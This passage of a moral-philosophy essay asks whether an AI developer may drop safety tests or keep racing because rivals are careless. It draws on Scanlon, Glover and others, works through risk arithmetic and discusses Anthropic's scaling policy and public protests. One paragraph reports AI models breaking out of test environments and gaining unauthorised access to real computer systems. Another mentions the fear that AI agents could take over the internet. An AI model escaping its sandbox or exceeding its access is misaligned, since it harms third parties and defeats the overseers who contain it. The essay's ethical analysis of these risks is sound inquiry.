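Scanlon was writing about individuals, but his division helps with Alder, Birch and Cedar. After Cedar releases its untested model, Alder can refuse to sign another pact with Cedar, stop sharing research and be glad when Cedar's sales fall. Pacts, shared research and sympathy are forms of goodwill, and Cedar has lost its claim to them. But Alder never did Cedar a favor by testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, so it can't withdraw that testing in response to Cedar. If Cedar's own managers still have a claim not to be killed, so does a nurse in Lagos who has never heard of the company.

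Scanlon's inclusion of promises is a problem for a developer that wants a rival's misconduct to cancel all its obligations. It suggests that Cedar's general bad character would not free Alder from its promise. Alder would need a narrower reason from the bargain itself, such as a condition in the promise.

The example of the knife attacker shows that even basic claims have exceptions, but only against the person who makes the threat. The stranger may hit her attacker, but she may not shove a passer-by onto the knife to save herself. For the harder case of war, Gibbard gives the common view that nobody may aim to kill civilians to break enemy morale, even in a war that needs to be fought, but that bombing a weapons factory may sometimes be permissible although civilians will foreseeably die. A developer that goes ahead doesn't aim to kill anyone, so its defenders will prefer the comparison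 with the factory. But the bombing is justified, if at all, by the importance of destroying the factory and the lack of a less harmful way to do it. The enemy's earlier bombing of a city doesn't make the civilians near the factory any more liable to be killed.

### Doing more because others do less

Some philosophers defend a principle that seems to favor a developer with careless rivals. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), David Miller considers a group of agents who could avert a harm by acting together and who each know their fair share of the work. He asks whether, when some of them shirk, the others must do more to make up for it. His examples include fishing quotas and national targets for greenhouse gas emissions.

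In the clearest case, two children are drowning in a pond and each of two adults nearby could easily save one, but one adult does nothing. According to Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Liam Murphy thinks nobody ever has to do more than they would if everyone were doing their part, even when children are drowning. On this view, the other adult may save one child and stop. Miller reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks primary responsibility for the second child stays with the adult who did nothing.

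Anja Karnein thinks there can be a duty to take up the slack when others fail to do their share, though she grants that this is unfair and that those others remain responsible. The rescuer's duty to the second child is separate from what is fair between her and the other adult. Zofia Stemplowska, who applies her argument to refugees, also defends a duty to do more when others default, provided that someone is in dire need and the burden of helping is reasonable.

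Finley agrees that the rescuer must do at least some of the bystander's share, and blames the bystander for the unfairness. He calls this a double wrong, against both the child the bystander fails to rescue and the person who has to do his work. His real-life example is the Italian navy's search for migrants in the Mediterranean, which began after a 2013 shipwreck killed more than three hundred people. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Its complaint was against other governments, and would have made little sense if addressed to the people in the water.

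Finley also points out that "expect" has two meanings. We can expect others to do their part, meaning that they ought to, while also expecting them to do nothing, meaning that we predict it. A developer with a careless rival should plan for that carelessness, which may mean doing more itself, but the rival remains answerable for everything it should have done.

Murphy and Miller argue that people need not do more when others do less, but neither argues that people may do less. Murphy's rescuer at the pond must still save one child. Testing its own model was always a developer's share, so a developer that drops its safety tests because a rival did is not refusing extra work. Even if Murphy and Miller are right, their arguments could excuse a developer only from work beyond that share, such as paying for safety research that a rival has abandoned or giving away a filter that rivals should have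 built themselves.

The dispute also concerns aid, meaning help for people whose trouble somebody else may have caused. In the river example, the first owner may have to clean his waste more thoroughly once the second stops cleaning his. The extra cleaning keeps the first owner's own waste from killing people, so a limit on how much he must help others wouldn't excuse him from it, even though he seems to be taking up slack and could fairly bill the second owner.

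### Causing a danger and failing to prevent one

Philosophers disagree about whether, and how far, we have duties to aid strangers. Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* that nobody disputes our duties not to harm them. The usual explanation is that someone who harms you makes you worse off than you would have been without him, while someone who merely fails to help you doesn't. Lichtenberg returns to the example of the child in the pond and supposes that the bystander pushed her in. Most people agree that he then has more reason to rescue her than if he hadn't, even if he pushed her by accident.

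She warns that this shows less than people think. The person who pushed the child has one more reason to act, but we don't learn how strong it is compared with the reason any passer-by has. If the child's life already gives a passer-by a very strong reason, their duties may not differ much in strength. For AI this favours restraint, because the stakes are so high that even a duty of aid would be strong. But a developer would find a duty of aid easier to escape, by pleading cost or saying it had done its fair share, so it matters whether restraint is a duty of aid or a duty not to endanger.

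A developer seems more like the person who pushed the child than the passer-by, because it trains the system, decides how to test it and puts it on sale. Some of the danger also reaches outsiders without any rival's involvement. Huamani (2026) recounts in *'Gambling with our lives'* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The AI company Hugging Face was among those attacked. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but the companies' own models caused them during tests rather than after a sale.

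Other dangers are less direct. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the terrorist does the killing and the developer has only made it easier. We still hold suppliers partly responsible. A chemist who sells the ingredients of nerve gas without checking who is buying them does something worse than failing to prevent a murder, though not as bad as committing one. How far he is to blame depends on what he could have foreseen and how easily he could have checked. Developers test for this kind of misuse, so they can hardly call it unforeseeable.

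A reckless AI developer may end up harming no one, but it will still have wronged the people it endangered. In the same way, a drunk driver who gets home safely has wronged the people he could have hit, because they had a claim that he not risk their lives. The first step of the argument therefore covers endangering people as well as harming them.

The most troublesome reply is that a developer who goes ahead may harm nobody if a rival is about to create the same danger anyway. This follows if harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The duty not to endanger the public would then not forbid going ahead. Companies, arms dealers and individual researchers all use some version of this excuse.

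### "Someone else will do it anyway"

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished two excuses that are easy to confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. The other is that if I don't do this, somebody else will.

Glover tests the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's bowl. On the next, each takes a single bean from every bowl. Every bowl held a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry as before, but now each bandit can claim that no villager would notice the bean he took. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, however little difference he made to any one villager. The same reasoning applies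 to several developers who each relax their safeguards because the increase in risk seems too small to matter.

The excuse that someone else would do it instead is better, but people often use it when someone else is doing it too. If a hired killer turns down a job and another takes it, there is still one murder. But if one AI developer stays out and another goes ahead, there is one dangerous system where there might have been two.

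Suppose that existing systems carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a new developer's system would have a 5 percent chance of causing one by itself, independently of the others. The new system matters only if the others don't cause a catastrophe first, so it adds 5 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 4 percentage points. In general, a new system with risk *p* adds *p*(1 − *R*) to an existing risk *R*. Rivals' carelessness therefore reduces the risk the developer adds, but not by much unless catastrophe is already likely. Even at an existing risk of 90 percent, the new system would add half a percentage point, which is still a large risk to everyone's life.

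The assumption of independence can overstate the risk that a second system adds, because two systems with the same flaw might go wrong in the same circumstances. It can also understate the added risk, because one developer's release might push its rivals to hurry. A developer that relies on this excuse needs some reason, beyond the existence of rivals, to think that its own system adds next to no risk.

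Sometimes replacement is exact. A chip factory's whole output might go to a rival if one developer cancels its order, or a company might hire a new researcher the week after another resigns. Even then, the excuse has an odd result, which Finley illustrates with a larger pond. Six children are drowning, and each of three swimmers can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. The first swimmer complains that they left him extra work. Jones answers that Smith was never going to help, so even if Jones had done his part, the first swimmer would still have had to save three. Smith says the same about Jones. If both answers were good, two people would have left their work to a third without either of them treating him unfairly.

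To avoid that result, Finley borrows an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on voting. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, but Goldman counts everyone who voted for the winner as having contributed to the victory, just as several people pushing a car all contribute to its movement. By the same reasoning, Smith and Jones both contributed to the first swimmer's burden, although neither could have lightened it alone. Two developers that each excuse themselves by pointing to the other are in the same position. If both excuses were accepted, neither developer would have to answer for the danger they created together.

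This doesn't settle how bad it is to contribute when one's own refusal would have changed nothing. Most people think a hired killer commits murder even if a colleague was waiting to take the job. He had a duty to his victim not to kill her, and he broke it himself. Glover was wary of this sort of reply because it can sound like caring more about avoiding guilt than about what happens to other people. He preferred to look for further effects of refusing, and refusals often have them. Others may follow the example, or at least find it harder to pretend that the work is innocent. Those effects may be larger for a developer than for most people, since a leading company that stops over safety is news all over the world. Still, if refusing would not have changed anyone's danger, the people at risk would have a weaker complaint than if it would have saved them.

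### What lone restraint costs

Another objection is that the duty is too demanding for a company that has to carry it out alone, since the losses might ruin it.

Defenders of the duty often answer that a heavy burden can excuse us from helping, as with Klosko's burning building, but never from the duty not to kill. Lichtenberg argues that avoiding harm seemed easy when people thought of harm as assault or robbery, but has become very demanding now that flying, heating a house and buying clothes all contribute to harming someone. She thinks that how far a person's duty goes depends partly on how demanding it is, and that this holds for negative duties as well as positive ones. A defender of restraint therefore can't simply reply that the burden is irrelevant.

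But Lichtenberg's examples differ from a developer's situation in ways that mostly strengthen the case for the duty. No single person's driving or shopping causes the harm, and people can't get through an ordinary day without some driving or shopping. There are only a few frontier developers, each contributes a lot to the risk, and nobody needs to build the most capable AI to live. A developer stands to lose mainly revenue, investors' money and a leading position. Those losses matter to real people, including employees who had no say. But most of us think a restaurant has to stop serving contaminated meat even if it will lose all its customers to the dirty restaurant next door.

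A developer also brings some of the cost on itself, for example by signing long contracts for computing power. Someone who takes out a loan for a delivery van can't use the repayments to justify speeding past a school.

Keeping up tests and safeguards is much less demanding than abandoning the frontier altogether, so the objection that the duty demands too much is fairly strong against a duty to leave the frontier but weak against a duty to maintain those protections. A developer that could keep its tests but drops them to match a rival can't justify doing so by showing how terrible it would be to shut down.

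A subtler worry is that steadfast restraint rewards careless rivals. L. J. Cohen raised a version of this worry about aid: if everyone knows that conscientious people will make up for the rest, those tempted to shirk will be more tempted. In the same way, a company that will keep its safeguards no matter what has given up a threat that might have kept its rivals careful. Telling them that it will be careful only while they are would be more effective.

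The difficulty is that carrying out the threat would endanger other people. If Alder threatened to stop checking its models for help with biological weapons unless Cedar kept checking its own, Alder would be using the public as a hostage. It can put pressure on Cedar in other ways, such as publicity and support for laws that would bind both companies. Lichtenberg, writing about her own problem, similarly thinks it is legitimate, even desirable, to make people's duties easier to carry out. A law that made every developer wait would remove most of the cost of waiting, so a company that finds it too costly to wait alone has a strong reason to press for one.

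### Coxon's resignation and the MisAnthropic Statement

Two recent protests come close to this argument. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had worked for three years on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself, and that they were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and say so more plainly in private.

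According to Nolan, he thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He rejected that belief as a reason to go ahead. The Washington Times quotes him as saying that going ahead should take "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that the gamble was not one to launch "from a private company's Slack", an office messaging service. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that compares his thread with Amodei's essay of the same week, quotes him as saying that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

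Coxon placed the burden of proof on those who want to race, and he objected that a company was making this decision for everybody. Both points fit the first step of the argument, since people who face a danger can demand a justification for it. He put his hopes in agreements between American companies to slow down, which he thought the summer's incidents had made more achievable, and he didn't write that a developer must stop alone whatever its rivals do. He also didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

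Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They all accept the danger but disagree about what follows from it. Amodei, at least, concludes that Anthropic should slow its pace without halting.

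Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The excuse that someone else would do the work is much more plausible for an individual than for a company, since a large developer can fill most vacancies. Coxon was in that position himself, and he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. If his departure had any effect on the danger, it was probably through publicity. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, whereas a quiet resignation would have reached hardly anyone.

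The second protest came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build it ...". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

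According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's announcement also cited the removal of the pause commitment in February. It is strange to say this was done "quietly", since Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons and an executive defended it to TIME. But the charge that the company warns of a danger and races towards it doesn't depend on how it announced the change.

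The statement is mainly an accusation of hypocrisy and of seeking power. It contains no claim that Anthropic must hold back while others go ahead, and the introduction above it describes the company's rivals as racing too. The signatories, who numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*), couldn't all have endorsed such a claim. They include both the heads of groups that campaign for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny also signed, but the statement is only three sentences long, so we can infer little from their signatures about what they think a developer owes to whom.

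Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told reporters that the signatories all recognised the danger of a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This remark bears most directly on the dispute over restraint, because Hendrycks was criticising the belief that the world is safer if a careful company builds powerful AI first. A developer can hold that belief and still accept that it owes the public protection.

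## The case that a careful developer protects the public by continuing

A developer can accept that the public has a claim on it, and that a rival's misconduct doesn't cancel that claim, and still decide to continue. People who face a catastrophe have little reason to care which company's model would cause it. If a careful developer stops and careless ones don't, those people may end up in more danger, in which case the developer would have protected them better by continuing.

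A developer that claims to protect the public by continuing has to show that continuing makes people safer. Showing that a rival broke an understanding between them would be enough if the developer were arguing that its duty had lapsed, but it doesn't help here. On this argument, the developer still has a duty to the public, but the duty now requires something different. In the same way, Ana must still look after Ben's cat when it falls ill, but she has to do different things for it.

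### The argument as Anthropic makes it

Anthropic worries that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. This worry rests on a claim in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that what matters to society is the total risk of catastrophe from all developers. Anthropic adds that responsible companies that fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research.

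Amodei explains how staying in business might make other companies safer. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes the others to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against badly made ones. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI might hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

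Suppose Alder's model helps somebody make a pathogen that kills a woman. Alder could tell her family that its presence in the market had lowered the total risk by making Birch's and Cedar's models safer. If Alder's only duty was to keep total risk low, it did its duty. Her family could answer that Alder also owed her a duty not to endanger her with its own product, and that it needs a justification for breaking that duty strong enough to outweigh it. The family seems right to me, or at least Alder can't assume they are wrong, because a developer is more like the man who pushed the child into the pond than like a passer-by.

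### Karnofsky's reasons against promising to pause alone

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of continuing. He led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post in which he speaks only for himself, he argues that it was never a good idea to get responsible companies to slow down alone when others won't.

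Karnofsky's main reason is what he calls the grey zone. This is the period when a company can no longer make a good case that the risk from its models is low, but can't yet convince most people that the risk is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in the grey zone. He thinks a company that paused there to raise the alarm would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

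That is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone. But a pause can also protect people directly by keeping one more dangerous system out of the world, even if no one takes notice. The people at risk can also fairly question a company in the grey zone, since it can't show them that its models are safe.

Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. This view is in tension with Anthropic's own description of a collective action problem. A pact might work if rivals would hold back given some assurance about the others, but only a law will stop companies that want to race whatever happens.

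His other reasons concern the promise itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to protect its models against state-backed thieves within about two years, and he saw no way to do that without something like a pause, possibly for years. Everyone knew that declaring a model dangerous enough to trigger this requirement could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A promise that tempts a company to misjudge its own models can leave the public worse informed. But independent testers would ease this problem without the company giving up the promise.

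Karnofsky thinks it could become right for a company to pause alone, and not only because of the consequences, but he has very little confidence that anyone could write down the circumstances in advance. He has a private document about them, which he may publish in some form. If one of those circumstances arose, even a non-binding list would let outsiders ask why the company was continuing.

### Adding up the risks

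Suppose Birch has followed Cedar in dropping its tests, and each of their systems now has a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Alder is more careful, and its system has a 2 percent chance. These figures are invented, and the three risks are assumed to be independent.

The chance that all three systems turn out to be harmless is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 90.3 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 9.7 percent. If Alder stops and nothing else changes, the chance that both remaining systems are harmless is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.2 percent, and the total risk falls to about 7.8 percent. Alder's system is half as risky as either rival's, but continuing still adds nearly two percentage points to the total. Even if Alder cut its own risk to half a percent, the total would be 8.3 percent, which is higher than if it stopped.

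Alder's continuing lowers the total risk only if it reduces the danger from Birch's and Cedar's systems, either by making them safer or by protecting people from them. Both rivals would have to come down from 4 percent to about 3.0 percent or less. If only Birch responded, it would have to halve its risk to about 2 percent. As a rule of thumb for small risks, Alder must remove more risk from its rivals' systems than it adds with its own, so being safer than they are is not enough.

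Alder might object that its rivals' risk wouldn't stay at 4 percent if it left. They might hire its researchers, buy its chips and hurry to win its customers. If that raised each rival's risk to about 5 percent, the total would be back where it started. Anthropic has a similar fear, that the least careful companies will set the pace. But a leader's departure could also slow the others down, since they would have less to catch up with, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

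The calculation also depends on which decision it is meant to inform. Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. Suppose that is true of Alder, and that its example has already brought Birch and Cedar down to 2.5 percent each. With Alder still at 2 percent, the total is about 6.8 percent, against 7.8 percent if Alder had never existed. But if its rivals would keep their new safeguards after it left, stopping now would bring the total down to 4.9 percent. In that case Alder should stop, even though its existence has lowered the risk. To justify training its next model, it needs to show that its rivals' improvements depend on its continuing, or that continuing would lead to more of them.

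### When endangering people can be the lesser evil

A fire crew sometimes stops a wildfire by burning a strip of land in its path. Most of us think the crew may do this near people's homes if the wildfire is really coming, digging a trench wouldn't be enough, the people put at risk are safer on balance, and the crew warns them, watches the burn and puts it out if the wind turns. The same reasoning gives four similar conditions for a developer that endangers people in order to protect them. These conditions apply a common moral idea, and neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky proposes them as a test.

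This argument holds only if rivals are actually creating the danger and the developer's restraint would leave people exposed to it. Anthropic wrote in the July 2026 version of its policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", though the company thinks it likely enough to prepare for. A developer may plan for that situation in advance, but it may not act on the plan until the situation arises. The company's sense of urgency has grown since then. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

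The case for continuing holds only if no less dangerous option would protect the public equally well. Besides racing or quitting, a developer could keep selling its existing models to fund safety research while holding back the next one. It could also settle for second place, since Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down somewhat on its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay will last until January at the earliest. Amodei said no particular incident prompted it. The company is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to speed up its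 own AI research.

The effect of these steps is probably small. Lifland (2026) estimated it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Still, a company that can wait six weeks owes the public some explanation of why it couldn't wait twelve.

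Slowing down together would be better, but the risk of being sued makes a private pact harder unless a government grants a waiver. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case in which four consumers use the companies' public statements to accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaching American antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI.

Lifland would reverse the order of the steps. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would partly serve to show China that the offer was serious. He would resume only if negotiation failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. His policy covers more than one company, but its structure suits a lesser-evil justification because going ahead is the last resort.

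This argument works only if continuing makes the people whom the developer endangers safer. Anthropic uses a broader test of whether its models do the world more good than harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But a developer that excuses its share of the danger by arguing that rivals would build AI anyway must accept that rivals would bring most of the cures too, so it can't take credit for those cures.

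Finally, the developer still has to tell people about the danger, press for rules that would bind every company including itself, and stop when any of the other conditions fails. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A lesser-evil justification would end earlier, because even if safe AI might still be possible, Anthropic would have no excuse for endangering people once its continuing no longer made them safer.

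### METR's escape clause

Karnofsky quotes a passage from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that comes close to these conditions. METR wanted careful companies to be able to adopt such policies without handing the lead to careless ones. It suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if it believed that the risk from others' progress was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for everyone, and tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this exception, that its work was no longer safe and that its own systems were part of an immediate danger of catastrophe.

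This covers the need, the alternatives and most of the duties that remain. But METR didn't ask whether continuing would leave anyone safer. In the example above, Alder could exhaust its other options, confess to the authorities and continue, and still raise the total risk from 7.8 to 9.7 percent. METR also didn't include a point at which the developer must stop again or require it to tell the public directly.

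Karnofsky would now tone down the words about unacceptable and immediate risk. He thinks METR's passage overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger. He also thinks there is no single line that companies would cross early enough for serious harm to be preventable but late enough for governments to listen.

He may well be right about the evidence, but the admission was the most valuable part of the clause. Anthropic's current policy goes further than METR did in some ways, because it requires the company to publish its reasoning. It falls short in others. Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation, but it doesn't have to have exhausted the alternatives. It must publish the special analysis of competitors only if it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high. A company in the grey zone might go for years without judging the risk high, even though it couldn't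 show that the risk was low. It would be better to require the admission as soon as the company can no longer show that the risk is low, because it could then honestly publish the sentence "We can't show that this is safe."

### When every developer reasons this way

Developers who continue in order to protect the public from one another can create the danger they are trying to prevent. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each continue because the other two won't stop. Each is right about the others, but only because all three act on the same belief. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players likewise responded to their opponents' earlier unsafe choices and took more risk when they were behind.

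Each developer may also think that it is the careful one. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each believe that their own risk is 2 percent and the others' is 4 percent, at most one of them can be right.

Karnofsky would answer that some rivals would race whatever Anthropic did. If so, the belief that they will race isn't self-fulfilling. But this has to be true of particular companies, and a developer can find out by publicly offering to stop if named rivals also stop, on terms that outsiders could check. If the rivals refuse, the developer has better evidence for continuing. A developer that won't make the offer probably has other reasons to continue besides its rivals.

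Amodei answers differently, saying that the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company draws others into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. His criticism applies more to leading than to taking part. A company that stayed a little behind would pull its rivals less strongly towards good practice, but it would also give them less reason to hurry.

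### The judge's financial stake

A developer that decides it must continue for the public's sake also decides to keep making money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest sum on record according to Ortutay. Its leaders may be entirely sincere, but money can still influence their judgment, as it can for a surgeon who is paid for each operation and recommends many.

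Karnofsky's account of the old policy makes this worry more serious. The prospect of a costly pause put pressure on Anthropic to judge its models harmless. Anthropic removed most of that pressure by removing the pause, but it now has to judge whether continuing makes the world safer, and just as much money depends on the answer. This question is also harder to test, because a laboratory can measure whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but nobody can observe how the world would have gone without Anthropic.

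A company's stake in the answer doesn't make the answer wrong, but it is a reason to get a second opinion, as patients do when a surgeon recommends an operation. Anthropic plans to use outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and who publish their own comments on its reasoning. It has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and is required to use them only when the Trust asks for a review, or when a report covers highly capable models and omits much important information. Their comments may also arrive after the company has made its decision. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework". Lifland would rather give the government power to block dangerous models. He expects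 the government to make contested judgements, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

### Whose safety pays for the gain

A developer can be right that continuing lowers total risk and still treat some people unfairly. Suppose that by continuing, Alder lowers the risk of a deadly biological attack from 5 percent to 3 percent in rich countries, which can afford its defensive tools, but raises it from 5 percent to 6 percent in poor countries, which can't. If equal numbers of people live in each, the average risk falls from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. People in the poor countries would have good reason to say that Alder had increased their risk to reduce other people's.

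A defender can reply that this doesn't happen with the very worst catastrophes. Human extinction threatens everyone, so a lower total risk gives each person alive a better chance of survival. That is a strong reply, but it covers only the dangers that fall on everyone alike. For other dangers, Alder would have to check that each group it endangers is safer, and not rely on an average.

Alder's model may still cause the deaths of some people who would have lived if Alder had stopped, even though continuing improved everyone's chances of survival. Similarly, a vaccine that saves thousands may kill a few. But patients, or their parents, can usually refuse a vaccine, and doctors can tell them the odds. The people Alder endangers cannot refuse, and Alder is mostly guessing at their odds.

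## Could people at risk reasonably reject a rule that lets restraint lapse?

People who can't refuse a danger can still ask whoever creates it to justify it to them. T. M. Scanlon bases his theory of right and wrong on that demand. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he counts an act as wrong if it would be forbidden by general rules of behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject".

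In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on a real or imagined agreement. He thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism* that some people are so modest that they don't object to bad treatment, so a theory that relied on actual acceptance would let others take advantage of them. A developer therefore can't justify a risk to its customers by pointing out that they keep using its products.

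### How the test works

In Suikkanen's account, we first list the principles that could govern a kind of situation. For each one, we imagine that people generally adopted it and work out what life would be like for people in each position. Anything that makes one of those lives worse is a burden, and it gives anyone in that position an objection to the principle. We then compare the strongest objection to each principle, one person's against another's. If the strongest objection to one principle is weaker than the strongest objection to every alternative, nobody can reasonably reject that principle.

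His example is an act that mildly amuses the people who do it and does little harm to a victim once, but serious harm to someone who suffers it repeatedly. Allowing the act gives some people a little amusement and makes other people's lives miserable, while the worst complaint against forbidding it is the lost amusement, so the principle that forbids it is preferable.

Scanlon requires an objection to come from a person's position rather than from personal quirks, so bodily harm counts, and so does being unable to rely on what others tell you. Nobody may object that a principle permits wrong acts, since the test is supposed to explain which acts are wrong. And people may object only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's best-known case, equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones and is giving him very painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt the World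 Cup final for fifteen minutes. Each of the millions of viewers would lose far less than Jones is suffering, and they can't combine their complaints to outweigh his. On Scanlon's view, the number of people affected matters mainly as a tiebreaker.

The test compares principles rather than single acts because people need to know what they can count on. Scanlon calls this "security", a word he borrows from John Stuart Mill. Promises would be worthless if people could break them whenever someone else would gain slightly more from their doing so, but a rule against ever breaking one would require people to let a child drown in order to meet a friend at a café. Any exception, including one for AI companies, therefore has to be important enough to justify the assurance everyone loses.

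### People with nothing to trade

Another view in the social contract tradition descends from Hobbes, and its best-known modern defender is David Gauthier. It holds that morality consists of the forms of cooperation that self-interested people find mutually advantageous. Frontier developers can offer one another delay, research and access to tests. A nurse in Lagos has no chips or models, and she can't slow anyone down. Voters and large customers have some bargaining power over developers, but she may have none. If developers owed restraint only to those who could do something for them in return, they wouldn't owe her any.

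In Gerald Gaus's gentler version, every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a principle to having none. Scanlon objects that a single person who thought some others unworthy of help could then veto any duty to help them. By the same reasoning, one executive who cared only about winning could veto a rule that protected everyone outside the industry.

Scanlon's test gives the nurse the same standing to object as the executive. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, traces the theory to the idea that people have an equal standing to demand justifications from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Hobbesian may also want to justify himself to others, but only because doing so helps get them to serve his interests.

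The theory has trouble with some of the people a catastrophe would affect. Critics doubt that infants, who can't assess reasons, can have reasons to reject principles. That makes little difference here, because the adults around them face the same danger and have the same objection. People who would never be born are a harder problem. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, points out that merely possible people can't reject anything, and he would let the rest of us appeal to how bad an outcome is in itself. Without that change, the test probably understates what is wrong with risking human extinction.

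### Three rules for developers

Suppose again that Alder, Birch and Cedar have agreed to test their models, and that Cedar has released one without testing it. Three rules might govern what Alder may do next. Scanlon didn't propose these rules, but the comparison below is based on his theory.

1. The matching rule: a developer may drop its safeguards once a rival has dropped its own.
2. The ceiling rule: a developer may never impose more than a set level of catastrophic risk, whatever its rivals do.
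3. The exception rule: a developer may go above that level only if continuing lowers the total risk to the people exposed, on evidence that outsiders can check and the public can see.

The nurse can speak for people at risk. Someone should also speak for people who stand to gain from AI, such as a man with a fatal illness that better models might help to cure. Alder's staff and owners have jobs and savings to lose. Of Alder's rivals, Birch has kept its word and Cedar hasn't. All these people would die in the worst catastrophes, so even Alder's owners have some reason to want it to be careful.

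### The matching rule

Under the matching rule, the protection Alder gives the nurse depends on what Cedar does, which she can't influence. When Cedar drops its tests, her danger increases, and the rule then allows Alder to increase it further. She gets nothing in return for the second increase. The rule also doesn't limit its size, since Alder needn't keep any safeguards if Cedar keeps none.

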